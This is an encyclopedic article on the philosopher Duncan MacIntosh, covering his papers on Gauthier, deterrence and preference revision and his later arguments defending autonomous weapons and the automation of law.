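# Duncan MacIntosh, philosopher of rational choice and autonomous weapons

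## MacIntosh's career and his move from rational choice to the ethics of war

Duncan MacIntosh is a professor of philosophy at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Canada. He has worked mainly on two subjects. From the late 1980s he wrote about rational choice, asking what makes a person's decisions, intentions and wants rational, and whether a fully rational person would also behave morally. From 2014 he wrote about war and national security, and joined the philosophers who defend some uses of autonomous weapons systems. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human decision. An example would be a drone that patrols a stretch of sea and sinks the warships its sensors pick out.

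MacIntosh had worked on threats and promises for a quarter of a century before he turned to autonomous weapons, and the later work grew out of the earlier. Someone who makes a threat or a promise tries to settle now what she will do later, when she may no longer want to do it. Launching an autonomous weapon similarly settles what will happen later, when the person who launched it may no longer be able to stop it.

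### Education and posts

MacIntosh took his BA at Queen's University in 1979, his MA at the University of Waterloo in 1981 and his PhD at the University of Toronto in 1986, according to his Dalhousie University faculty page, *Duncan MacIntosh*. Dalhousie's Killam Trust funded his postdoctoral fellowship in the spring and summer of 1986. He thanked the trust in *Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh, 1989), which lists Dalhousie as his affiliation. He was chair of the philosophy department in August 2015, when Dalhousie University profiled him in its news pages, and Oxford University Press also lists him as chair on its page for *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a book he co-edited in 2021. He runs his introductory course largely as a conversation. Local readers voted him best professor in a Halifax poll by The Coast (*Best Professor 2005*, 2005).

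### Papers on Gauthier and rational choice, 1988 to 2013

Most of MacIntosh's early papers respond to David Gauthier of the University of Pittsburgh, above all to his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier wanted to derive morality from instrumental rationality alone. Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are, so a burglar who waits until the family has gone on holiday is being instrumentally rational.

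Decision theorists make the idea exact with expected utility, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability and adding the results. For someone to whom each dollar is worth one unit of utility, a free ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning $50 has an expected utility of 5. Maximizing means choosing the action, intention or preference with the highest expected utility for the chooser.

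The obstacle to Gauthier's project is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents must each cooperate or defect, and neither can influence the other's choice. Each agent ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as defecting while the other cooperates, both cooperating, both defecting, and cooperating while the other defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. So two maximizers both defect and get their third-best outcome when they could have had their second-best.

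Gauthier tried to solve this problem by arguing that a rational person would adopt a disposition to cooperate with others who share it, because people who can recognize this disposition in each other do better than people who lack it. He called such a person a constrained maximizer, and held that she acts rationally and freely when she keeps an agreement, even if cheating would benefit her more at that moment.

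In 1986 Richmond Campbell gave a talk on this to the philosophy colloquium at Dalhousie, and *Two Gauthiers?* began as MacIntosh's response. He asked how cooperation could be both constrained and voluntary. If the disposition to cooperate is a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a hypnotic compulsion, that makes the agent cooperate whatever she wants at the time, then she is constrained, but she isn't choosing, and by Gauthier's own standard her action isn't rational. If the disposition is instead a new set of preferences, in which she values cooperating with like-minded people for its own sake, then she cooperates willingly, but nothing is constraining her. MacIntosh thought the preference reading was philosophically correct, and he used it to build his own theory that a rational person may replace a basic preference when having a different one would better serve the original.

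He developed this theory in articles published in the early 1990s in journals including *Philosophical Studies*, the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. The last major article, *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh 2013), came two decades later. In it, he tested the standard theory and two versions of Gauthier's against Gauthier's own criterion, that obeying the correct theory of rationality should best advance the aim of rationality itself. He found problems in all three and offered a replacement.

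Some of these papers already touch on war or machines. A 1991 paper, whose abstract is on the online philosophy archive PhilArchive, discusses nuclear retaliation and the deterrence paradox, in which sincerely intending to retaliate prevents harm but retaliating would only add harm. Gauthier had said that if forming the intention to retaliate maximizes utility, carrying it out is rational. MacIntosh called the general principle behind this incoherent, but he defended the conclusion about retaliation on the ground that the retaliator acts on preferences it was rational for her to adopt. In another paper that year, he reviewed six proposed ways of reaching cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, including one in which each agent hands the decision to a machine that will cooperate provided the other agent does likewise. *Two Gauthiers?* also lists, as a possible mechanism, the deadman switch, a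 device that acts when its operator no longer can.

MacIntosh also wrote on other subjects. In 1986 he and Julia Colterjohn published a short note on whether the sentence "I am here now" can ever be false. He also argued against W. V. Quine's thesis that there is no fact of the matter about which translation of a language is correct. In a 1994 article he proposed a test to decide between scientific realists, who say that theories are unlikely to keep predicting better unless they are getting closer to the truth, and opponents who attribute the success to luck. In moral philosophy he asked what people should do when they cannot bring themselves to accept the best moral code. A 2006 chapter addresses an objection to the view that social policy should meet needs first, which is that some people's need for expensive life-prolonging treatment could use up the resources for everyone else's needs.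 MacIntosh suggested that the need to be kept alive is no different in kind from the need to carry out one's projects.

### The Penn center and the meetings of 2014 and 2015

MacIntosh moved from this work to the ethics of war through the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL), an institute within the University of Pennsylvania's law school. Its founder, Claire Finkelstein, is a professor of law and philosophy who had brought rational choice theory into legal theory. CERL's *Annual Report 2014-2015* lists MacIntosh on the Executive Board, together with Christopher Morris, who also works on practical rationality, and lists Gauthier on the Advisory Council. So when MacIntosh began to write about weapons, he was partly among people he had argued with, or alongside, for years. His biography in the report gives his latest interest as what the prisoner's dilemma and the deterrence paradox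 imply about agency, commitment and value, and does not mention weapons.

The others at the center were new company for MacIntosh. He told Dalhousie University in 2015 that the center was in effect a recurring conference, where many of the same people met to discuss similar themes. They included defense executives, soldiers, civil servants, spies and whistleblowers, as well as academics. One question he mentioned from the meetings was "Should we even build a robot with the capacity to decide who to kill?"

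CERL had put that question to a conference on 21 and 22 November 2014, six months after the first United Nations meeting of experts on such weapons in Geneva. The organizers started from the US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapons system and asked whether a definition should depend on what the system can do or on how its operator uses it. Opponents of the weapons featured prominently. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield whom MacIntosh would debate in 2018, gave an address on keeping weapons under human control, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch sat on a panel about a ban.

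MacIntosh moderated a session called "The Rationality and Morality of Automaticity". The program in CERL's *The Conference* shows that its theme was close to his earlier work. The organizers asked whether an action is easier to justify when it is part of a series that runs automatically, as one might say of carrying out a nuclear threat. They assigned Gauthier's 1994 article on assurances and threats, an essay by Larry Alexander on the doomsday machine, and Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. In Kavka's puzzle, a person can win a fortune just by intending to drink a toxin that will make her ill for a day, but she will have no reason to drink it once she has the money. The readings also included a draft by MacIntosh, whose title described both an argument that rule-of-law values require the automation of law and a defense of autonomous weapons in war and peace. He later published on the two themes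 separately, the first in a law journal in 2016 and the second in the 2021 chapter "Fire and Forget".

In autumn 2015 Duncan Hollis held a one-day workshop at Temple University's law school, co-sponsored by the International Committee of the Red Cross and Gary Brown of Marine Corps University. Hollis explained in Opinio Juris' *Autonomous Legal Reasoning* (2016) that specialists on cyberwar, drones and autonomous weapons tended to talk in separate circles, though all three technologies can operate without direct human control, and that he wanted to bring the specialists together. Among other questions, he asked whether the law of war can address only states and individuals, or could also supply rules for the weapons themselves. He announced that the *Temple International and Comparative Law Journal* would publish short pieces from the workshop that spring or early summer. MacIntosh's article,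 which argues that the rule of law itself calls for automating law as far as possible, appeared in the journal's spring 2016 issue.

### The 2021 volume on lethal autonomous weapons

CERL customarily follows each conference with a book of essays. MacIntosh edited *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Re-Examining the Law and Ethics of Robotic Warfare* (2021) with Jai Galliott of the Australian Defence Force Academy and Jens David Ohlin, a Cornell law professor and fellow member of CERL's board. Its contents clearly reflect the 2014 conference. One part is titled "The Rationality of Automaticity", and at least two chapters, one by M. L. Cummings and one by Matthias Scheutz and Bertram Malle, have the same titles as drafts on the conference's reading list.

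The editors called their introduction "An Effort to Balance the Lopsided Autonomous Weapons Debate". The publisher's description likewise says that the public had received "a heavily one-sided view of Killer Robots", and promises to return some balance. This may be a fair description of public discussion, but it fits the academic debate less well. The reading list for 2014 already included Ronald Arkin, Michael Schmitt, and Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, writing against a ban or in reply to its supporters, and Sharkey, Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell on the other side.

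Oxford University Press lists the book's seventeen chapters in four parts. The first part, "The Case for Lethal Autonomous Weapons", opens with MacIntosh's chapter and has three others. One of them questions whether meaningful human control should be required, meaning that a human must make, or be able to overrule, decisions to use lethal force. The second part deals with human values and includes survey research on attitudes to autonomous systems. The third covers automaticity and the fourth, "Developing Meaningful Human Control", safeguards. No part makes the case against the weapons, and Galliott wrote or co-wrote five of the chapters, so the book is better read as a counterweight to opposing views than as a balanced survey.

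The contributors do not all agree. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja argue in *Balancing the lopsided debate*, a summary linked to their chapter, that the humanitarian benefits of autonomous weapons might sometimes be so large that using one becomes a legal or ethical duty. Armin Krishnan, by contrast, compares autonomous weapons to bioweapons because they may prove uncontrollable, and proposes enforced transparency as the remedy. Austin Wyatt and Galliott want regional norms to limit accidental clashes.

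Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, argues on both sides of the debate over autonomous weapons. He first answers Heather Roff, who had argued that even a war of self-defense is disproportionate if the defender plans to use such weapons. (Proportionality here concerns the decision to go to war, and requires that the war's harm not outweigh its good.) Roff thought the weapons would embitter the enemy, making peace harder to reach, and would set off an arms race that made war more frequent. Drawing on unpublished work by MacIntosh, Phillips replies that if states went to war too readily because they could fight without losing soldiers, the fault would lie with leaders who failed to picture the consequences or had no policies to restrain them. He also argues that any unequal fight produces bitterness. Phillips adds that the states able to build autonomous weapons are mostly large,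 stable democracies with plenty of oversight, and much of his reassurance depends on that assumption.

Phillips then raises a difficulty of his own. A just war needs a proper authority, meaning that a state or another political body must decide to fight it. If a weapons system can begin hostilities without human involvement in the decision, he finds it unclear whether any such body has decided, or who would answer for the result.

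PhilArchive's citation counts, a rough guide to how much notice a work has attracted, suggest that MacIntosh is still read mostly for his early papers. "Preference's Progress", a 1991 paper on Gauthier, and the short note on "I am here now" have twelve citations each, while "Fire and Forget" has two and the Temple article has three.

### Other writings on war and security

Between 2019 and 2024 MacIntosh also published a series of essays on other security questions, most of them in Oxford volumes and several on topics that CERL had taken up at conferences. The first, on secret legislation in the "war on terror", begins from Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could not be a language that only one person could possibly know how to speak properly. Nobody could correct such a speaker, so there would be no difference between her using the language correctly and merely thinking she did.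 Similarly, if only one official is allowed to know what a secret rule demands, there would be no difference between her obeying the rule and believing that she obeys it.

His 2021 chapter on foreign interference in elections appeared in a book edited by Hollis and Ohlin. MacIntosh suggests that countries meddle in each other's elections when they have a legitimate stake in the outcome but no formal voice in it. If they are given a voice, he thinks, they will offer arguments instead of trying to wreck the discussion. This seems plausible for a neighbor worried about tariffs or a shared river. It would work less well against a government that benefits from its rival's disorder, since that government would still benefit from the disorder after being heard.

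Two further chapters defend things that most people condemn. One, from 2022, offers a limited defense of destroying cultural heritage in war, which the law treats as a war crime. MacIntosh points out that the monuments of oppressive cultures may be painful reminders of subordination to the people they oppressed, or may even help to maintain it. The other, from 2023, defends the arms industry with a parable about a psychopath whose self-serving act happens to have good moral consequences. Similarly, MacIntosh argues, firms willing to profit from weapons can help in moral emergencies that people with ordinary scruples could not resolve. However, the parable leaves open who would buy the weapons, and a seller without scruples is as useful to an aggressor as to his victim. The chapter's volume shares its title with a conference that CERL ran in April 2015 in partnership with the arms manufacturer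 Lockheed Martin, which CERL also lists among its sponsors for that year.

A second 2023 chapter concerns moral injury, the psychological damage soldiers can suffer from what they have done or seen. MacIntosh is puzzled that soldiers sometimes suffer it after doing the right thing, and that decisions exhaust them even when the right choice is obvious or when it is so unclear that nobody could blame them for choosing either way.

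MacIntosh openly returns to the tools of his Gauthier years in his two most recent pieces. In a 2023 article on space policy, he treats spacefaring nations as players in prisoner's dilemmas, because fighting in such a fragile environment would defeat its own purpose. Following Gauthier, he recommends that they share space with other rational nations and exclude those that are irrational or oppose anyone else being there, using force only on the ground. He also recommends that they give every nation an incentive to cooperate.

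The 2024 chapter is about grey-zone conflict, hostile acts that stay below the level of open war. Each attack does little damage, but the damage adds up, and the victim cannot tell when it has become serious enough to resist. MacIntosh argues, in part, that attackers exploit their victims' uncertainty about how much they care, or should care, about what is under attack. He had discussed nearly the same problem in a 2010 essay on procrastination, where each small indulgence seems harmless and no particular one is clearly the place to stop.

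That chapter is his latest publication in PhilPeople's *Dalhousie University Department of Philosophy*, a listing that runs into 2026. He has continued to speak on the subject. According to Dalhousie University's *Our Department*, he gave a keynote address on 17 January 2026 at a conference on the philosophy of AI and technology that the Philosophy Students' Association of the University of Manitoba held in Winnipeg. PhilEvents' announcement, *Philosophy of AI and Technology*, lists Karina Vold of the University of Toronto as the other keynote speaker, with a talk on problems of value alignment, the task of getting AI systems to act on the right values. MacIntosh titled his address "I, Robot; I, Roboticist; I, Philosopher", and in the subtitle called himself a "philosophical gadfly of the military-industrial complex". Socrates compared himself to a gadfly that stings a large, sluggish horse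 to keep it awake.

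## Whether a rational person can change what she basically wants

MacIntosh argues that a rational person may replace a basic preference, something she wants for its own sake. He came to this theory by asking how rational people could make threats and promises that others have reason to believe. Most of his argument for what he calls preference revision concerns two imaginary situations.

### Two situations in which commitment pays

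Gregory Kavka described the deterrence paradox in 1978. An enemy will attack a leader's country unless she sincerely intends to retaliate, and probably won't attack if she does. The enemy can read her character, so she cannot bluff. She cares only about minimizing the total harm to everyone. She therefore ranks no attack first, an unanswered attack second, and an attack followed by retaliation last. The encounter happens only once, so retaliating would kill more people without deterring anyone in future.

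The other situation is a prisoner's dilemma with extra stages. The agents rank the outcomes in the usual way, but they first adopt dispositions, then meet, read each other's dispositions and get a chance to promise to cooperate. They then part and choose separately. An agent who is truly disposed to cooperate with others like her can therefore win their cooperation.

On the standard theory of rational choice, neither commitment is possible. An action is rational only if it maximizes, and an intention is rational only if the intended action is. Once the missiles have landed, retaliating would give the leader her worst outcome. She knows this beforehand, so she cannot sincerely intend to retaliate. The enemy knows this too, and attacks. Her position is especially odd because her aversion to harm stops her from preventing it. Likewise, neither agent in the prisoner's dilemma can sincerely promise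 to cooperate, because cooperating does not maximize.

### Gauthier's two theories

Gauthier's first solution, in a 1984 article and in *Morals by Agreement*, was to call an action rational if intending it maximized the agent's utility. Intending to cooperate and intending to retaliate both do this, so on this view carrying out either intention is rational, even though a leader who retaliated would be killing people to no purpose.

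Ten years later, Gauthier (1994) took back the part about retaliation. In *Assure and Threaten*, he proposed that it is rational to keep a commitment only if one still expects to be better off keeping it than if one had never made it. In one of his two stories about farmers, a farmer's crops ripen a week before her neighbor's, and he will help her harvest if he expects her help in return. By the time his crops ripen, her harvest is in and she is about to retire to Florida, so she would lose nothing by cheating. But even if she helps him, she is better off than if she had given no assurance and harvested alone. So she can rationally keep her word, and therefore can give it sincerely.

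In the other story, a farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane if his neighbor stops contributing. If the neighbor stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer with a ruined lane. Had he never made the threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which would have been better for him. So he cannot rationally carry out the threat or sincerely make it. Gauthier allowed threats that belong to a beneficial policy, such as a firm's policy of answering every price cut with one of its own. But he thought no policy could be beneficial enough to justify an "apocalyptic" threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out.

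The new test also excludes some useful promises. In one of Gauthier's examples, a person who promises to exchange help has a 0.8 chance of getting 8 and a 0.2 chance of getting nothing, for an average of 6.4. If she makes no promise, she gets 5. With bad luck, keeping the promise would leave her worse off than never having made it, so she cannot sincerely promise to help whatever happens, and her neighbor will not accept a weaker promise. Gauthier accepted such losses. MacIntosh objected that this means choosing intentions to avoid the worst possible outcome instead of maximizing. For example, a leader who refuses to threaten avoids a small chance of her worst outcome but accepts an almost certain attack.

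### The reversion problem

MacIntosh also thought that neither theory could deliver the commitments that Gauthier wanted. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, developed an objection that Mark Vorobej had made to the 1984 theory. Applied to the leader, it runs as follows:

1. Before any attack, being disposed to retaliate maximizes, because it will probably prevent an attack. So she should adopt that disposition.
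2. The enemy attacks anyway. Her disposition can no longer prevent anything, and she still wants as little harm as possible.
3. She has not yet retaliated, so she can still ask which disposition to have. Being disposed not to retaliate now maximizes.
4. By Gauthier's own standard, a rational action expresses a disposition that it maximizes to have. So she should not retaliate.
5. She and the enemy can both work this out in advance. So she cannot sincerely intend to retaliate, and she deters nobody.

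The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma once the other agent has been persuaded, so Gauthier's theory recommends the same actions as the standard one. Gauthier replied in correspondence that an agent whose commitments would revert in this way is not deliberating in the most advantageous way, since others would know that her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agreed, but thought that Gauthier had not described a way of deliberating that avoids the problem.

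MacIntosh raised the same objection against the 1994 theory, where it is less convincing. By then Gauthier held that a person who is benefiting from a commitment should choose only among actions compatible with it. A farmer who decides to cheat once her own crops are in breaks that rule. MacIntosh replies that her aim, which was supposed to justify the rule, has not changed and is now better served by cheating. So the two disagree about whether a rule that was beneficial to adopt still binds someone when breaking it would benefit her.

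A leader might try to prevent reversion by making her disposition to retaliate irrevocable, like a doomsday machine inside her head. MacIntosh accepts that installing such a disposition could be rational, but denies that she would then be choosing to retaliate after an attack. He compares her to a poisoner who repents after his victim has drunk the soup. The poisoner killed freely, but he is not choosing to kill while he weeps and holds the victim's hand. In 2013 MacIntosh imagined an actual doomsday device, perhaps an exoskeleton that would force the leader's finger onto the button. She may rationally arm it even if retaliating would be irrational, because arming it is the only thing she does voluntarily. Gauthier wanted retaliation to be something she would freely and rationally choose after the attack, and MacIntosh still hoped to show how it could be.

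### Replacing the preference

MacIntosh's solution keeps the standard theory and changes what the leader wants. Before any attack, she wants as little harm as possible. She would be more likely to get this if her basic preference were to minimize harm unless attacked, and to retaliate if attacked. So she comes to have that preference. She can now sincerely intend to retaliate, because retaliating would best satisfy the preferences she will have then. She has no reason to revert after an attack, since she no longer wants to minimize harm in every case. Similarly, an agent in the prisoner's dilemma comes to care more about keeping her agreement than about the advantage of breaking it.

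MacIntosh (1992) refined the new preference in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*. If no threat could have made the enemy's attack less likely, retaliating would be pointless, and so would wanting to retaliate. The leader should therefore come to prefer retaliation only against attackers whom her readiness to retaliate could have deterred. An attack does not prove that the attacker was beyond deterrence, because deterring someone means only lowering the chance that he will attack. MacIntosh also wants the change in preferences to be as small as possible. The leader still hates harm in all other cases, and someone offered a million dollars to intend to drink Kavka's toxin comes to want that one glass but does not come to like nausea.

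*Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993) gives MacIntosh's general test, which is that a set of preferences is rational to hold only if holding a different set would not make what the first set favors more likely. Suppose you have no marbles and want as many of mine as possible. I am tired of guarding them, so I offer you five if you come to want exactly five. You should change your preference, and you will be happy with the result. But suppose I offer you five only if you come to hate marbles. MacIntosh says you should still change, although you will then be stuck with five marbles you don't want.

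To defend this, he distinguishes the satisfaction of a preference from utility. A preference is satisfied when the thing preferred comes about, even if no one still prefers it. Utility, in his sense here, requires that the person still prefer it at the time. People buy life insurance to provide for their families after they die, when they will get no utility from anything, and nobody calls this irrational. So a rational person can aim at satisfaction without utility. This is a good answer to the claim that a preference must survive to be satisfied, but a weaker one to the case of the hated marbles, because people who buy life insurance don't expect to end up opposed to what they are arranging. MacIntosh replies that a person has no rational duty to serve a future preference that she does not care about now. If she now wants to spend her money on movies, but knows that at fifty she will wish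 she had bought a house, she cannot maximize on both preferences at once.

### The 1992 calculation

In his 1992 paper, MacIntosh assigns numbers to the leader's choice. Acquiring the preference to retaliate has a 0.99 chance of saving 100 harms and a 0.01 chance of ending in 100 harms, so its expected utility is (0.99 × 100) − (0.01 × 100) = 98, though the manuscript prints 97.9. Retaliating would certainly cause 50 harms, so MacIntosh gives refraining a value of 50 and concludes that the leader should acquire the preference. If *p* is the probability that deterrence works, acquiring the preference has an expected utility of 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100. On these figures, it is better than refraining only if *p* is more than 0.75.

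MacIntosh assumes that the two quantities are comparable because the leader cannot both have the preference and refrain from retaliating. But that does not put them on the same scale, since the 50 is what she would save by not retaliating after an attack, while the 98 is what she can expect before anyone has attacked.

It would be better to count the expected harms of both policies from the same moment, before any attack. On MacIntosh's figures the worst outcome contains 100 harms, and retaliation causes 50 of them, so the attack presumably causes the other 50. If the leader keeps her old preference, the enemy attacks and she doesn't retaliate, so there are 50 harms. If she changes it, the expected number is 100(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that deterrence works. That is 1 harm when *p* is 0.99. Changing her preference therefore has the lower expected harm whenever deterrence works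 more than half the time, so the correction helps MacIntosh. But the threshold rises as retaliation becomes deadlier. If retaliation would cause nine times as much harm as the attack, deterrence has to work more than 90% of the time.

Both calculations show that, before an attack, the leader has reason to adopt a different standard, but not that retaliating would be good by her original one.

### The argument that no aim can be permanent

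A critic could reply that the leader's original aim was the right one, and that a rational person would have kept it. Many philosophers think that some aims, such as bringing about good states of affairs or obeying universal moral laws, are always rationally required. In 2013 MacIntosh offered what he called a "master argument" against all such views:

1. Suppose there is an aim, X, that a rational person must always have.
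2. She must then do whatever best advances X.
3. She must never form an intention to act against X, even a conditional one, because acting against X is irrational and nobody can rationally intend an irrational action.
4. Whatever X is, there could be a situation in which having such an intention would make X more likely. The deterrence paradox is an example.
5. There could also be an action, A, that would produce the intention in her, such as a visit to a hypnotist.
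6. She must do A, because it advances X. She must also not do A, because it would give her a forbidden intention.
7. This is a contradiction, so there is no aim that a rational person must always have.

MacIntosh concludes that the aim has to change when advancing it requires an intention to act against it. Minimizing harm can still be good, he suggests, but the leader no longer has reason to pursue it in every case. He compares her to small children, who want food and approval for themselves. Their parents can see what they want, and reward them only when they start to care about fairness for its own sake. If it can be rational to acquire moral aims because they serve selfish ones, he thinks, it can also be rational to give up a moral aim because doing so serves that aim.

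The argument depends heavily on inferring that if it is irrational to form an intention, it is also irrational to do anything that would produce it. Kavka had accepted that a leader might rationally arrange to acquire an intention that she could not rationally form directly. Gauthier considered a similar view, on which it can be rational to make oneself irrational. He rejected it because it makes rational deliberation self-defeating, but he did not claim that it was formally inconsistent, and MacIntosh's argument needs that claim.

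Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, gives an example that helps the critics. Smith has a brain condition that would make her psychotic if a certain event happened. People who might otherwise cause the event are afraid of what she would do, so she declines a cure. She deliberately leaves herself prone to irrational behavior, yet she seems perfectly rational. As Kroon notes, Smith does not intend the psychotic behavior, so her case is not quite like deterrence. But it suggests that an action can be rational even when it would lead to something irrational. If so, A is rational, the intention it produces is irrational, and there is no contradiction.

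Kroon also rejects the premise that nobody can rationally intend an irrational action. He thinks it rests on a false assumption, that a person can form a conditional intention only by first judging that the action would be rational when the time came. He argues that a fully rational leader can intend to retaliate even though retaliating would be irrational. If he is right, she can deter the enemy without changing any of her preferences.

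MacIntosh considers two ways of resisting the argument. One is to say that the leader faces a dilemma, in which she ought to do A and ought not to, and that many philosophers already accept such dilemmas in ethics. MacIntosh answers that a theory with dilemmas still fails to tell her what to do. He adds that its defenders present it as true, and it cannot be true that A both is and is not rational. But someone who believes in dilemmas need not say that A both is and is not rational. If a person has made two promises and can keep only one, it may be true that she ought to keep each of them.

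The other reply is to build a restriction into the aim, so that the leader aims, for example, to minimize harm but never by means of an intention to cause harm. MacIntosh then imagines a demon who will make her violate this aim immediately unless she does something that gives her a conditional intention to violate it later. He thinks she has a duty to comply with her aim as often as possible, so she must do what the demon wants, and the contradiction returns. However, many people who believe in such restrictions would deny that there is a duty of this kind. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill an innocent person usually thinks it wrong even when the killing would prevent her from killing two others later.

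### Objections to preference revision

MacIntosh's papers discuss several objections from people who read his drafts. An obvious worry is that the leader acts in bad faith, since she hated harm and now arranges to want some of it because wanting it is useful. MacIntosh replies that she does not deceive herself, since she knows throughout that retaliation is harmful and only her attitude to the harm changes. In 2013 he added that the charge assumes a permanent aim that she should have stayed faithful to. He gave a similar answer to an editor at the journal *Ethics*, who suggested that the life of someone forced to carry out a nuclear threat is going horribly, whatever she has come to want. Both later answers rely on the master argument, so they are only as strong as it is.

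Kavka, who refereed the 1992 paper, objected that MacIntosh's account led to a regress. If the only reason to have a preference is that it serves an earlier one, and the same goes for the earlier one, it is hard to see why satisfying any of them should matter. MacIntosh answers that having a basic preference means caring about the thing preferred. People are born with some preferences, and it is reasonable to keep them unless different ones would serve them better. This stops the regress, but it makes an inborn taste for cruelty as reasonable a starting point as an inborn taste for chocolate.

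It is also unclear whether preferences respond to reasons of this kind. Howard Sobel pointed out that the usefulness of preferring something seems to be a reason to want the preference, but not yet a reason to prefer the thing itself. MacIntosh acknowledges that beliefs work this way, since an offer of money for believing a claim is not evidence that the claim is true. He thinks preferences are different because they don't have to meet a standard like evidence, and that a fully rational person's preferences would change automatically once she saw the advantage. People who cannot do this may need a pill or a hypnotist, and must weigh the drawbacks of using one. His real-life example is a teenager who finds that others will accept him only if he stops needing their approval. But such changes are usually slow and depend heavily on habit, so they don't show that seeing the advantage is enough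 to change a preference.

Everyday agreements raise a related doubt. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* (Mintoff 2002) describes someone who accepts thirty dollars now to mow a lawn for the next ten weeks. Mowing it was not worth her while before she agreed, but afterwards it seems rational. On MacIntosh's theory, she must have come to want to keep such agreements for their own sake. Mintoff prefers Gauthier's explanation, that her intention is itself a reason to mow, and argues against explanations on which the intention makes mowing rational by changing her preferences. Sobel thought Gauthier's explanation made intentions look like magic.

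Someone might object that a person who changes this much would become a different person, and so could not be serving her own ends. In the 1993 paper, MacIntosh imagines Christ acquiring the values of Dr. Strangelove to deter an evil empire. He argues that Christ would survive the change, because his new values would have developed rationally from his old ones, as new beliefs develop from new evidence. Brainwashing him into the same values might create a different person.

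The most troubling objection is that the theory permits monstrous values. MacIntosh accepts that once the leader has changed, the suffering retaliation would cause is no longer a reason for her not to retaliate. He denies that this makes her a monster. He says people would have called her one if she had done nothing to prevent the destruction of half the planet, and that she cannot be obliged both to keep her aim and to change it. But a critic can approve of what she did before the attack and still condemn the retaliation, since these are different actions.

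MacIntosh also considers whether the leader would be insane. If sanity requires certain values and she has given them up, then a rational person is not always sane, which he finds implausible. Alternatively, sanity may require no particular values, or different values in different situations, and he leaves the question open.

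## The argument that the rule of law calls for automated law

In his work on commitment, MacIntosh had conceded that real people might need a pill or a hypnotist to become as rational as his theory required. His argument about law starts from a similar shortfall. People accept rules and then apply them badly, and he thinks machines could apply them better. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, an article that came out of the Temple workshop, argues as follows:

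1. The purpose of the rule of law is that people live by principles, impartially and to everyone's benefit.
2. Human officials are inevitably partial, biased and weak-willed. They get tired, and they cannot work out everything that their principles imply.
3. Engineers could build machines without these failings.
4. So machines could serve the purpose of the rule of law better than people do.
5. So anyone committed to the rule of law should automate the making, administration and enforcement of law as far as possible.

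An obvious objection is that fallible people would write the programs. MacIntosh answers that programmers can take their time, while colleagues check the code, overseers look for bias and interest groups give their views. This is a good answer for mistakes that come from haste or temper, but a weaker one for prejudices that the programmers and overseers share. A faulty program would also repeat its mistake in every court that used it, whereas a biased judge affects only the cases before her.

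MacIntosh also argues that a machine doesn't have to master all of morality, because societies already divide moral labor. Legislators make laws, judges decide guilt and penalties, and police decide whom to arrest. An expert at gathering evidence need not know how to pick a jury. A machine only has to do one job as well as the fallible people who do it now, provided that the whole system still works as well as before. Some of these jobs are already nearly mechanical, and he describes officials who use a checklist to decide which refugees to admit as very slow cogs in a machine that happens to have human parts.

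However, people in these roles also keep a check on each other. Police can report that a law isn't working, and judges can question whether it is constitutional. A machine that took over one of these jobs would have to provide that check too.

### Rote law and deliberation

How much of law a machine could take over depends on what law is. On what MacIntosh calls the rote conception, law consists of clear rules, such as a one-hour parking limit, that officials apply literally and without exception. On the deliberation conception, law is a continuing debate about inherently ambiguous rules, such as a ban on "unreasonable" searches, and people can always contest whether a rule fits a case.

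Rote law looks easier to automate. Even if law is deliberation, a machine could handle the parts that leave little to argue about, such as parking fines and income tax. But MacIntosh thinks even rote law poses a difficulty, because knowing what law is includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, and he doubts that another law always specifies when. For example, a driver with a dying passenger may have to decide whether to run a red light. MacIntosh accepts that a machine that obeyed blindly would not fully understand law, and that it would have to take part in morality to take full part in law.

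He nevertheless thinks that people vastly overestimate how hard it would be to build a useful machine. He imagines one that sentences offenders. A human interviewer rates an offender's remorse from one to ten, and the machine gives lighter sentences for higher scores. MacIntosh suggests that we might find this good enough, though it sounds crude, because law and morality leave a lot of latitude about the right sentence. We might even learn from it how little detail our idea of justice contains. The machine would treat equal scores equally, but an interviewer who likes an offender may see more remorse in him, so the score could bring back the partiality that MacIntosh wants to remove.

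For law as deliberation, MacIntosh imagines a machine that acts as a judge. Each side presents its interpretation of the law. The machine picks one at random and searches past decisions for statements that imply the corresponding verdict. If it finds them, it sets them out as premises and announces the verdict; otherwise, it tries another interpretation. MacIntosh thinks that people who didn't know about the random choice might find the judgment plausible. Human judges, as he understands it, also start with a reading that strikes them as right and find the citations afterwards. And if several readings are equally defensible, there is no single correct answer that the machine could miss.

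A coin favors neither side, so MacIntosh's machine is unbiased. But it could give opposite verdicts in two identical cases, and treating like cases alike is also part of the rule of law. Nor could anyone persuade it, because making an argument stronger gains nothing once it has survived the search for citations. Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* that a fair hearing requires a judge whom each side has some chance of convincing. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the law professor Eric Posner said in an April 2026 lecture on AI judges that he wants close cases to go to a human, "so we can argue about it".

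MacIntosh's "WebGeneral" would advise soldiers. Platoon leaders would answer questions about the importance of a target and the risks to soldiers and civilians, and the system would authorize only missions that respected the law-of-war rules of distinction, necessity and proportionality. These rules require armies to spare civilians, use force only for military need, and keep harm in proportion to the objective. Like the sentencing machine, WebGeneral would depend on the estimates that people gave it.

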